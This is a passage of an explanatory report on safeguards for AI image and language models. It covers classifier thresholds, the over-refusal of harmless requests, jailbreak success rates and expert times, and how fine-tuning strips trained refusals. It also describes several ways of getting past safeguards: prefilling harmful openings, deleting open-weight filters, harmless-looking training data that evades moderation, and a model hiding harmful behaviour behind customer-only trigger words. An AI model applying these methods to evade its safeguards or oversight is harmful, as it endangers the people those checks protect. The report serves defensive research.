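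Real safeguards show a similar trade-off. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, of OpenAI's language models on harmful and harmless biology requests. With its safeguards on, GPT-6 Astra failed to refuse 17.1% of the requests that SecureBio wanted refused, down from 33.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But it also refused 4.7% of the harmless requests, up from 1%. The two models differ in more than a threshold, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of changing one.

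### A 1% chance, a hundred times

A diffusion model starts from fresh noise each time, so a user who presses the button again gets a new picture, and the classifier has to judge that one too. Say that 1% of a user's attempts get a forbidden picture past every check. The chance that n attempts in a row all fail is 0.99ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is

P(n) = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of getting past the block, the chance that at least one succeeds is 9.6% for 10 attempts, 50% for 69, 63.4% for 100 and 95.1% for 300. If the provider cuts the success rate to 0.1% per attempt, the chance for 100 attempts falls to 9.5%. A block that stops 99 attempts in 100 can therefore deter a casual user and still fail against somebody who spends an evening trying. Some of OpenAI's tests account for repeated attempts by counting the model as successful only if it avoids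 giving unsafe help in all n attempts.

The formula assumes that the attempts are independent, and they often aren't. An average of 1% could mean that one request in 100 always works and the others never do. Repeating a failed request would then achieve nothing, so the user would have to try different ones. But a user who learns from each failure will do better than the formula predicts.

### What nudity detectors miss

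Researchers who attack image generators often use free, ready-made detectors to decide which pictures count as violations. Kharlapenko and colleagues checked those detectors against human labels. Members of the team labelled about 1,300 generated images as explicit violations, borderline cases, or weak or no violations, and counted only the explicit ones as violations. The table gives the lowest and highest results for nudity across four commercial generators from OpenAI and Google. Recall is the share of real violations that the detector flagged, and precision is the share of its flags that people confirmed.

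| Detector | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 5–24% | 17–71% |
| CLIP-NSFW | 11–77% | 23–63% |
| Q16-CLIP | 9–81% | 16–80% |
| InternVL2 | 79–95% | 19–35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70–91% | 51–68% |

NudeNet, an open-source nudity detector, missed at least three quarters of the violations from every generator. InternVL2, a general vision-language model, found most of them, but at least 65% of its flags were wrong. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best balance between missed violations and false alarms, but it had an advantage. The researchers wrote strict criteria for it and revised them after looking at false alarms, while they ran the other detectors at the thresholds used in earlier papers.

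The commercial services had presumably withheld the obvious cases already, leaving the detectors with the hard ones, so these numbers don't show that NudeNet misses most ordinary pornography. Human labellers found these cases hard too. Their agreement about nudity was only 0.46 to 0.57, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Still, a company that wants to catch the pictures its existing checks miss would gain little by adding NudeNet.

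Kharlapenko and colleagues also tested the threshold. They put a small open-weight FLUX.2 model behind OpenAI's moderation classifier and attacked it with programs trained to write prompts for forbidden pictures. With a lenient threshold of 0.85, three such programs succeeded in 2.9%, 8.3% and 13.0% of cases. When the researchers lowered the threshold to 0.05 and changed nothing else, all three success rates fell to zero. Training two of the programs against the strict threshold from the start didn't help either, because blocking their attempts also left them with almost no successes to learn from.

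The researchers didn't report how many permitted pictures the strict setting blocked. Its threshold of 0.05 withholds anything the classifier scores as even slightly sexual, which probably includes a good deal of swimwear. The researchers' own method still got past the strict setting with about 2.9% of prompts in small runs, as counted by an automated judge. On commercial systems from OpenAI and Google, that method had a human-verified success rate of up to 13%, while earlier methods fell to near zero under the same evaluation.

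### A checker that the user can leave out

Stable Diffusion's developers released it in 2022 with a safety filter meant to stop explicit images. The filter turned each finished picture into a list of numbers, compared it with stored lists for forbidden concepts, and withheld the picture if any match was too close. The developers hadn't explained which concepts were forbidden. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, worked out the filter's design and found that it checked for sexual content but not violence or gore. They could easily generate disturbing pictures that passed it.

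A better threshold would not have fixed this, because the filter wasn't designed to detect blood. The secrecy didn't stop outsiders from working out what the filter did, but it made it harder for honest developers to see what they still had to guard against. Rando and colleagues argued that future releases should come with full documentation of their safety measures.

This filter was separate code, like the filters that Black Forest Labs ships with its open weights, so people running the model at home could leave it out. The tutorial that Henderson and colleagues cite could therefore advertise a way to remove it in five seconds.

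The same filter on a company's server would have the same error rates, but users couldn't skip it. They would have to find a picture that it misjudged, and the company could count their attempts. A filter restricts only people who have to send their pictures through it, so improving its accuracy helps the hosted service but doesn't stop someone who has deleted the filter.

### Reading the answer together with the request

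Some of the most thoroughly tested output checks protect language models. Anthropic developed Constitutional Classifiers to stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The classifiers are named after a "constitution", a document describing the content the company forbids and permits. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma and colleagues (2025) used this document to generate a large set of artificial examples and trained two classifiers on them. One checked the request, and the other scored the answer as the model wrote it and could stop it partway. If the policy changed, the company could revise the document and generate new examples instead of collecting them by hand.

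The classifiers were mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks. A jailbreak is a way of making a request so that a model complies despite its safeguards. A universal one works for most forbidden requests on a subject, so one person can find it and many can use it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), also from Anthropic, reports that the first version of the system withstood universal jailbreaks well but refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic and added 23% to computing costs.

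Further tests exposed a weakness in the design. Each classifier checked only half of the exchange, and an answer can look harmless without the request. Jailbreaks that exploited this often made the model less useful, though. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions correctly, but only 32.3% and 49% under two such jailbreaks. A bypass can thus restore a blocked behaviour without restoring the full capability. The large gap between the two results suggests that an attacker might find another method that reduces accuracy less.

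Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with a single "exchange classifier", which reads the request and keeps checking the answer in light of it. This was harder to get past but cost 50% more to run. To save money, they then put a cheaper classifier in front and sent only the traffic it flagged, roughly 10%, to the exchange classifier. The cheaper classifier could flag traffic on weak evidence because a false alarm led to a second check, not a refusal.

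In the final version, the first check is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to internal numbers that the guarded model already computes as it writes. For a medium-sized open model, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

They average the probe's score over 16 tokens in training, so that one odd word can't mark a whole answer as harmful. They also had to deal with the fact that the training labels describe whole exchanges. A harmful answer may open with a harmless sentence, and ordinary training would push the probe to find that sentence suspicious. So they weight each position t in the text by its averaged score z before training on it:

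weight of t = e^z(t) / (sum of e^z over all positions)

Suppose an answer has three positions with scores of −4, −4 and 3. Their weights are about 0.001, 0.001 and 0.998, so the harmless first two positions have almost no effect on training.

During use, the probe scores every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model. The system then combines the two scores, weighting the probe's at 0.55 and the classifier's at 0.45.

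Testers tried to get each version to give detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. A "high-risk" bypass gave answers to more than five of them, each at least half as complete as an unguarded model's.

| System | Attempts | High-risk bypasses | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost (first row = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
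| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cheap classifier, then expensive one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The first row shows a later version of the 2025 design, which is why its refusal rate is below 0.38%. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the last system. They found one high-risk bypass, which took 30 hours, and no method that worked for all eight questions. They had found four such methods against the first system, after 27 hours on average.

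The reduction in computation is beyond doubt, but the gain in security is less certain because the counts are so small. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce between three and four high-risk bypasses on average, and would produce one or none by chance about 12% of the time. The systems also protected different Claude models, and the researchers changed the questions and rewards along the way. Cunningham and colleagues add that experts outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the third system, with much effort and automated tools.

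The refusal rate for the last system comes from December 2025, when Anthropic ran it alongside real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and it flagged one exchange in 2,000. Some of those were presumably real attempts at misuse, so the system would wrongly block fewer than one exchange in 2,000.

An image service shouldn't expect results this good for nudification. A classifier can refuse everything close to the subject of nerve agents and inconvenience almost nobody, because few people have an innocent need for detailed help with them. Refusing everything close to nudification would block many innocent edits, such as people putting themselves in a swimsuit in their own photos. An exchange classifier would help with edits whose meaning depends on both the uploaded photo and the instruction, but it still couldn't tell whether the person in the photo had consented.

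### When two checks make different mistakes

If a prompt filter and an output classifier each miss 10% of forbidden requests, and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of those requests get past both. If they miss exactly the same requests, 10% still get through, and the second check adds no protection. Using two checks can also block more permitted requests by mistake. If each blocks 0.5% of them, the two together can block up to 1%.

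A second check is therefore most useful if it fails in different cases from the first. When Cunningham and colleagues compared pairs of classifiers, the probe and a separate classifier gave different results on attempted jailbreaks more often than two separate classifiers did, although all of them were trained on much the same examples. Combining the probe with a small classifier also caught more attacks than combining two separate classifiers, and used less computation. OpenAI trains its model's refusals separately from its classifiers so that the two fail in different cases.

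Finding the error rate of a whole service requires testing its parts together. A company can't get it by multiplying the rates it measured for each part, because each block changes what is left for the others to catch, as thinking mode in Images 2.0 probably did for OpenAI's prompt filter.

The parts can also work in sequence during a single answer. In OpenAI's recent language models, a classifier reads the model's internal activity, and if that activity suggests that harmful text is coming, the service pauses the answer. A second check then decides whether to block the answer or let it continue. Checking is easier for an image service, since it can finish its checks before it shows the user anything.

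### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. This is roughly the number of hours needed to restore a blocked ability. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading language models released six months apart. The first took 10 minutes to jailbreak because a publicly known method worked, while the second took more than seven hours and required a new method. This increase of about fortyfold followed the introduction of extra layers of protection such as Constitutional Classifiers. AISI had still found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested.

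Both of those tests concerned biological misuse, which companies defend more heavily than almost anything else. Davies, who leads the AISI team that attacks safeguards, reports in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) that jailbreaks took about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. AISI also found that the model answered some forbidden requests without a jailbreak. A long time for one subject is weak evidence of a long time for another, and neither source gives a time for sexual images.

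More capable models weren't reliably harder to break. In a public attack competition, differences in general ability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in robustness. AISI concludes that security depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into it.

More recent published times are similar to the seven hours of 2025. In spring 2026, AISI needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. According to the security vendor Penligent, OpenAI's system card for the next model, GPT-5.6, reports that AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of tests before release, some within hours. The times rose steeply in 2025, and there is no published sign of another such jump. But the 2026 tests were about hacking and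 the 2025 ones about biology, so we can't tell from them whether defences against either have stopped improving.

Hours of expert work may also become a worse measure as attackers automate. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report, describes AISI's team sending one unnamed system thousands of automated questions until it produced instructions it had first refused to give. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that finds universal jailbreaks for even the best-defended systems.

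An outsider would usually need longer than these experts, who know the field and sometimes have help from the company. When AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, OpenAI gave it unreleased prototypes, let it read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations, and switched off some protections so that AISI could attack the others separately. But there are many outsiders, and they have no deadline.

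### Bans and quick repairs

A provider that monitors its service can respond to a series of attempts as well as to individual ones. If the service closes an account after five failures, the earlier user with a 1% chance per attempt has a 4.9% chance of success per account (1 − 0.99⁵) and needs about 20 accounts on average. The ban makes opening accounts the main obstacle, without making the classifier more accurate. Most people will give up if each account requires a new phone number or payment card, but the ban adds only a few minutes if an email address is enough. If the service notices only half of the failures, the user gets roughly twice as many attempts from each account.

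OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra describes several measures short of a ban. Accounts that reach a risk threshold go to a more thorough automated review and sometimes to a person. OpenAI can also make the model refuse requests from accounts the company considers risky, even if the model would accept the same requests from others. Such monitoring can connect steps that a user has spread over several conversations.

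These measures work better against weapon-making than against nudification. OpenAI worries less about a single harmful answer on biology because it expects a would-be attacker to need help with many steps, and each request is another chance to notice them. Someone who wants a fake nude of a classmate needs only one picture, and may have it before the service closes their account.

Repairs limit how long a discovered bypass keeps working. If 1,000 people a day use a shared method, fixing it in two days means 2,000 uses, while fixing it in a month means 30,000. OpenAI tests each new model against older jailbreaks and says that GPT-6 Astra showed no material relapse. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks, which it then worked to block. Four private firms found none that met OpenAI's criteria for seriousness, even though they could see which part of the system had blocked each attempt.

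Outsiders can't always confirm that a repair has worked. The Decoder reports that OpenAI changed GPT-5.5's safeguards after AISI broke them, but AISI couldn't fully verify the final version. Developers of open-weight models can't repair copies that people already have or ban those people from using them, and Davies reports that such models are about 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

### Why success rates don't compare

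An attack success rate is a fraction, and studies disagree about what to count in both halves of it.

The number of successes depends on the judge. When Kharlapenko and colleagues reran one earlier attack, its original judge counted successes on 55 of 75 prompts, but rescoring the same pictures with Gemini and stricter criteria left only 5. Another attack's success rate fell from 100% to zero. These attackers had learned to make pictures that satisfied a faulty detector, whether or not the pictures were actually forbidden.

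When each prompt gets several attempts, a study that counts pictures and one that counts prompts can also report very different rates for the same service. Kharlapenko and colleagues make three pictures from each prompt and count the prompt as a success if any of them breaks the rule. A rate of 13% per prompt could therefore mean that anywhere from 4.3% to 13% of the pictures broke the rule.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's tests of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of this large improvement is surely real, but some may come from the choice of prompts. In the system card's tests with a fixed set of prompts, attacking programs had written the prompts specifically to break past GPT models, so OpenAI expected the older models to do badly. If the hacking tests used prompts of that kind, the 59% partly reflects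 how OpenAI chose them. Neither figure estimates how often ordinary users succeed at jailbreaking the models.

Testers also differ in whether they continue after a refusal. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* tested 15 language models with single messages and with longer conversations. Single-message attacks succeeded 2.19% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 2.74% of the time against GPT-5.4. Longer attacks succeeded 11.16% and 24.68% of the time, respectively. Amazon's three Nova models resisted the longer attacks better than the single-message ones. Turning on step-by-step reasoning for one version of Grok lowered attackers' success rate by almost 45 percentage points in otherwise identical tests. A rate published for "Grok" could therefore describe the model with reasoning on or off.

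Honest tests of GPT-5.6 have given very different results. AISI reportedly jailbroke it in every round of testing. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports that the research organisation FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. By then, OpenAI had repaired the specific weaknesses that AISI found. FAR.AI also used only fixed attacks and deliberately left out any that adapt to the model's replies, while AISI's experts could change their approach as they went. The two organisations also define "universal" differently. FAR.AI counts a jailbreak as universal if it works on more than 75% of requests in at least one subject, while AISI looks for answers about as accurate as those of an unguarded model.

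The safest comparisons come from a single study that treats every system alike. Timm and colleagues tested four models this way in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), using forbidden requests about weapons and hacking. Finding a universal jailbreak by random search cost an average of about $58 for Grok 4.5 and about $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimate that finding one would cost at least about $14,000. The absolute numbers still depend on the attacker. Of 1,000 randomly assembled attacks, 63 (6%) were universal against Grok. When experts chose the combinations, 385 of 500 (77%) were universal against the same model. Gemini's share rose from 2% to 46%, and the other two models stayed at zero.

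## Refusals trained into the model

Unlike a filter, refusal training changes the model's weights, so anyone who downloads the model also gets its tendency to refuse. Further training can remove that tendency, and researchers have measured how much training this takes.

### How a model learns to decline

Suppose the dog breeders' club puts a chat model in front of its image generator and wants it to turn down requests for cats. The club can collect such requests, write a short refusal for each, and fine-tune the chat model to imitate the refusals. For every token of a refusal, training reduces

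loss = −log p(token | request, answer so far)

If the model at first gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.02 as the first token of its answer, the loss for that token is 3.9. Training changes the weights until the probability is, say, 0.95 and the loss is 0.05. The model generalises, so it also declines many requests for cats that weren't in the examples, and perhaps wrongly declines a few for caterpillars. To limit these mistakes, the club would add ordinary requests with helpful answers to the training examples.

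Companies usually add training on preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model writes answers, a scoring model trained on people's ratings grades them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) doesn't use a scoring model. The developer supplies a preferred and a rejected answer to each request, and training makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. None of these methods aims to remove what the model knows about cats.

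If the club's chat model declines a request, it doesn't call the image generator, which can still draw cats as well as before. Anyone who reaches the generator another way avoids the refusal. This is probably one reason DALL·E 3 refused so many more harmless prompts through ChatGPT than through OpenAI's developer interface.

The club could instead fine-tune the generator so that a request for a cat on a radiator produces a dog or a bare radiator. That change takes effect however a request reaches the generator. But most measurements of trained refusals come from language models, so they apply directly to a chat model that passes requests to the generator, but only by analogy to the generator itself.

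### The first few words

Refusals tend to start the same way. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) report that the chat version of Meta's Llama-2 7B opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of its responses to 330 harmful instructions. To test how much those words matter, the researchers supplied the first words of the answers given by the base version, which had no safety training. The base model answered 68.6% of the instructions harmfully on its own, but only 2.1% when its answer started with "I apologize, but I cannot". The same opening cut harmful answers from 85.4% to 1.0% for the base version of Google's Gemma. The base models had evidently learned from ordinary text how such a sentence continues.

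Safety training can therefore produce refusals while changing little except the opening of an answer. Qi and colleagues found that this is mostly what happens. They ran the base and chat versions over the same harmful answers and compared the probabilities that each gave to the next token. The two versions differed sharply over the first few tokens and much less after that.

The probability of a whole harmful answer is a product:

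p(harmful answer) = p(its opening) × p(the rest, given that opening)

The chance that a model gives a harmful answer is the chance that it begins one multiplied by the chance that it continues once it has begun. If safety training cuts the first from 0.5 to 0.001 and leaves the second at 0.9, the product falls from 0.45 to 0.0009. The model then looks safe in any test that lets it choose its own opening, but it would still continue a harmful answer 90% of the time if given the opening. When given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the Llama-2 chat model went on to give harmful content in 42.1% of cases, and with 40 tokens it did so in 57.0%.

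Ordinary training does little to teach a model to refuse once it has begun to comply. The example answers people write don't begin to comply and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that nearly always opens with a refusal almost never begins a harmful answer, so the scoring model has almost no harmful continuations to penalise.

Refusal also seems to take a compact form inside the network. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) found that it depends largely on one direction, meaning one pattern across the model's internal numbers. But a later paper, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), compared 11 sets of refusals and found a distinct direction for each, though with a common core. Refusals on safety grounds resembled one another more than they resembled refusals of vague or impossible requests.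 *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises evidence that recognising harm and declining are separate mechanisms, so a model can recognise a request as harmful and still answer it.

### What it costs to train a refusal away

If safety training mainly changes the first few words of a model's answer, a little more training should be enough to change them back. Researchers knew that a little training could undo refusals before they had this explanation. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful requests paired with harmful answers. The altered model then answered nearly any harmful instruction, including ones unlike the ten.

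A more recent case is Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. An April 2026 evaluation found it similar to GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 in abilities that could help with weapons, according to Nexairi's *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?*. One tester then trained away most of the model's refusals, and it kept its core capabilities, according to *Automated draft from LLL*, a machine-written digest.

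| Published | Model | Examples | Effort | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10 | Under $0.20 | Harmful answers rose from 1.8% to 88.8% |
| 2023 | Llama-2 7B chat | 10 | 5 training steps | Harmful answers rose from 0.3% to 50.0% |
| 2023 | Llama-2 7B chat | 100 | 50 training steps | Harmful answers rose from 0.3% to 80.0% |
| 2024 | Llama-2 7B chat | 100 | 6 larger training steps | Harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% |
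| 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | Not reported | Under $500, about 10 hours | Refusals fell from 100% to 5% |

The cost of training away refusals has risen from cents to hundreds of dollars, though the rise may reflect larger models rather than sturdier refusals. The Kimi K2 models have about a trillion weights, and any training costs more at that size. Five hundred dollars is still a tiny fraction of what it would cost to teach a model the underlying chemistry or programming. As with the password-locked models, the training unblocked abilities that the models already had.

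Fewer than ten examples can be enough to undo safety training. Microsoft (2026) reported that training on a single request, a fairly mild one about disinformation, did so in 15 open-weight language models with 7 to 20 billion weights. In the case it shows in detail, the model became more compliant in every category of a safety benchmark, most of which had nothing to do with disinformation.

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison, in *TamperBench*. They tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight language models, with up to 40 settings for each, and scored the answers from 0 to 1 by how compliant, specific and convincing they were. They counted a result only if the model kept at least 90% of its original score on a general knowledge test. All 21 models reached more than 0.74. Larger size didn't protect a model. After training on 64 harmful examples, a Llama-3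 model with 70 billion weights scored 0.93, while the 8-billion-weight version scored 0.83.

The condition about general knowledge matters because careless tampering can wreck a model. When Hossain and colleagues dropped this condition and pushed only for the most harmful-looking answers, one Qwen model's score on the knowledge test fell from 59% to 18%. A model in that state will agree to any request, but its answers may not be very useful.

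People also weaken a model's refusals by accident when they fine-tune it. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on a popular collection of ordinary instructions, and the share of harmful answers rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) found a similar drift in newer models from Alibaba and Google, though not in every category, and on copyright the fine-tuned models became safer on average.

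### Fine-tuning the image generator itself

A diffusion model refines the whole image at every step rather than generating it in sequence, so the finding about the first few tokens doesn't apply to it. Tests on image models are needed to show whether its safety training is shallow in some other way.

Black Forest Labs fine-tuned its FLUX.2 models in several rounds to keep them from producing non-consensual intimate imagery and child abuse material. Cinder tested early, intermediate and final versions, and Black Forest Labs fine-tuned the models further in response to Cinder's findings. The tests included requests to undress a clothed person, requests to combine several people into one picture, and indirectly worded requests. Human labellers judged whether the person shown was undressed and still identifiable.

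The company says the fine-tuning reduced vulnerabilities by 77–98% from earlier versions. The finished models had less than a tenth as many vulnerabilities as other popular open-weight image models, including some from Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. The smallest models, which people are most likely to run at home, did best.

The 77–98% is the better measure of the fine-tuning, because the comparison with other companies also reflects the filtering of the training data. But it is a relative figure. If an early version had failed on 40% of the prompts (an invented number), a 98% reduction would leave 0.8% and a 77% reduction would leave 9.2%, which is high enough to matter when a user can try again. Cinder is an outside firm, but Black Forest Labs commissioned the tests and published the results, so the tests fall short of an independent audit. They also predate the company's current generation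 of models, FLUX 3. AIAL's *FLUX.3* (2026) dates FLUX 3 to 16 July 2026, and Black Forest Labs now offers the weights of a smaller relative, FLUX 3 Image Klein.

Cinder's tests didn't cover retraining, so the nearest evidence is in Microsoft's report. Its researchers retrained a safety-trained version of Stable Diffusion 2.1 on ten prompts about sexual subjects, after which it produced explicit pictures again. Microsoft gave examples but no success rate, and Stable Diffusion 2.1 is an old model with different safety training from FLUX.2. Since Black Forest Labs filtered nude pictures out of its training data, someone retraining FLUX.2 might have to teach it anatomy as well as unblock it. Still, the safety fine-tuning alone probably wouldn't withstand retraining for long. In *SPQR*, Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025) found that even harmless retraining can bring back content suppressed in image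 models by many methods, though most of those methods erase concepts.

### Deeper refusals

One response to the finding about opening words is to train the later words too. Qi and colleagues wrote 256 examples in which an answer starts harmfully and then breaks off into a refusal, a situation that normal training leaves out. They fine-tuned the Llama-2 chat model on these examples together with harmless ones.

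| Test | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Computer-optimised text added to the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Unusual settings for choosing words | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model remained almost as useful. Its answers to ordinary instructions beat a reference model's 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8%. Fine-tuning on harmful examples still broke its refusals, although in several cases it did less damage than before.

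Newer methods also try to keep a model from giving harmful answers after the first few tokens. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trains a model in stages and reports about three times as much suppression of harmful answers as standard DPO. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, where the effect of ordinary safety training has usually faded, the suppression was 2.7 times as strong. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) relies on a model's internal recognition of harm, which gets clearer as a harmful answer grows longer. The method inserts the marker that normally opens the model's turn into the middle of an answer, because that recognition is easiest to read at the marker. This should help a hosted service, but people running the weights themselves can leave it out because it depends on the code that generates the text.

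### Training a model to resist retraining

In tamper-resistant training, the developer simulates fine-tuning attacks during safety training and adjusts the weights so that the safeguards survive them. The best-known version is TAR, from *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). Its developers tested it against 26 simulated attacks in biosecurity and 24 each in chemical security and cybersecurity, most of which ran for 500 training steps. They took the results as a sign that progress was possible, but acknowledged that protection varied against methods like LoRA and against some learning rates that weren't used in TAR's training.

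Later tests gave much worse results. Hossain and colleagues attacked the version of TAR that its developers released and found that it lowered the worst harmfulness score by 0.12 compared with an undefended model. But before any tampering, the defended model scored about 18% on the test of general knowledge, against roughly 45% for the original. About eight points of that gap came from answers in the wrong format and the rest from wrong answers. When the researchers applied TAR themselves to three models, it helped slightly on one and had no effect on the other two. Two other defences left the Llama models scoring 7–9% on the knowledge test, about what guessing would achieve, and the harmful answers mostly came back anyway.

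The defences did better against a weaker attack. Hossain and colleagues limited the attack to 64 training steps, made only 2% of the data harmful, and tuned the defences for that case. A method called Booster cut one model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07, but another's only from 0.56 to 0.41. A full-strength attack raised every defended model's score to at least 0.82. Tamper resistance may therefore protect a company that retrains a model on data containing a few harmful examples, but it does little against somebody who wants to remove the refusals.

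Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that developers' papers on such defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, while outside testers found that the best defences resisted several hundred. Hossain and colleagues did not test models that had never learned the harmful material, which is a separate approach.

### What a provider can check

A provider that sells fine-tuning keeps control of the training program, which gives it options that nobody has over a downloaded file. Qi and colleagues' 2024 paper proposes protecting the first few tokens. Ordinary training pushes the model toward each token of the customer's examples. Their method multiplies that push by a weight

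w = 2 / (1 + e^(−β × Δ))

where Δ is the logarithm of the token's probability in the original model minus its logarithm in the new one, and β sets how strict the limit is. At the start the two models are identical, so Δ is 0 and w is 1. Suppose that training has made some token 20 times as likely as before, which makes Δ about −3. With β at 2, the setting for the second to fifth tokens, w falls to 0.005 and the push all but stops. With β at 0.1, the setting for everything after the fifth token, w is still 0.85, and the customer's training carries on nearly as usual.

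After training on 100 harmful examples, Llama-2 gave harmful answers 88.9% of the time without this limit and 4.6% of the time with it. For Gemma, the figures were 81.6% and 1.9%. With the limit, both models learned most harmless tasks about as well as without it, though Llama-2 scored around four points lower on school mathematics. All the attacks tested were older than the defence, so the results don't show how well it would work against data written to get around it.

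Providers can also inspect the training examples. In 2023, Qi and colleagues' harmful data didn't trigger OpenAI's checks. The company's public moderation tool flagged 17 of their 100 harmful requests and 21 of the answers. GPT-4, given the usage policy and asked to judge, flagged all 100, so a better check was already possible. But neither model flagged another set of ten examples, which contained no harmful content but raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers from 0% to 87.3%. OpenAI may well have improved its checks since then, but Hossain and colleagues cite later research in which specially written data still got past the moderation of hosted fine-tuning services.

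Mixing the provider's own refusals into the customer's data helped more. Adding 100 refusals to 100 harmful examples cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers from 91.8% to 23.0%, still far above the original 1.8%.

The provider could test the finished model and refuse to run it if it fails, but the test can miss harmful behavior. Qi and colleagues showed this with a model much like a password-locked one. The model answered 4.2% of ordinary harmful requests, a rate an auditor might accept, and 63.3% when the requests contained a few extra words that only the customer knew. A provider can reduce this risk by continuing to run its classifiers alongside the altered model.

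### How far a refusal binds each user

An ordinary user of a hosted service can't retrain the model, but can often get past a refusal easily by rewording the request. In a July 2026 article for CTC Sentinel, a journal on terrorism, Adam Hadley of Tech Against Terrorism describes a test of 27 language models on requests for help with terrorism. When only the stated reason changed, from doing harm to research, compliance rose from 17% to 42%. About 15% of all the answers opened with a warning and then supplied the forbidden content. The testers sent each request only once, so a persistent user would presumably succeed more often. For nudification, a chat model's refusal probably stops much the same people as a prompt filter, so the service still needs checks on the picture.

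What customers can do to a model through fine-tuning depends on the controls the provider puts around the training. The 2023 evidence suggests that a customer could remove a model's refusals this way for less than a dollar. Black Forest Labs now offers retailers a hosted model fine-tuned on their own catalogue, and lists virtual try-on among its uses. Even a clothes shop with no bad intent could weaken the safeguards through such fine-tuning, so someone should repeat the nudification tests on each customised version.

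Trained refusals hardly restrict people who hold the weights, at least for language models of the sizes that researchers have tested. Most of these people don't need to do the training themselves, because they can find and download a model whose refusals someone else has already removed. Hadley's test included two such models from mainstream download sites, and they complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) warns that organisations may pick up altered models from such sites and reuse them without repeating the safety training.

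It is less certain how easily refusals can be removed from the largest new models. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026, and Hadley wrote that nobody outside the company could say how well its safeguards would resist deliberate removal. Removing refusals from models of that size is harder and often makes them worse at other things, but the image models that people run at home are far smaller.

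## Erasing a concept from an image model

Concept erasure is unlearning applied to one visual concept, such as cats, Van Gogh's style or nudity. A developer alters the image generator's trained weights so that it stops producing that concept and, ideally, still produces everything else. Black Forest Labs' safety fine-tuning of FLUX.2 has much the same purpose. By contrast, when a chat model declines to pass a request to an image generator, the generator doesn't change.

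Researchers have done most of this work on Stable Diffusion, mainly versions 1.4 and 1.5, because anyone can download and alter them. The figures below come from those versions, except those from one small test on a FLUX model.

### Training the model to steer away

Rohit Gandikota and colleagues published one of the best-known methods, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), in 2023. It reverses the guidance formula that makes a picture follow its prompt. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the original model. For a half-finished picture, the frozen copy predicts the noise twice, once with the concept's name as the prompt and once with no prompt. The two predictions give a target:

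target = e(no text) − k × [e(concept) − e(no text)]

The developer then trains a second copy until the copy's prediction for the concept's name matches the target. *AEGIS* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this target as the usual one for erasure methods.

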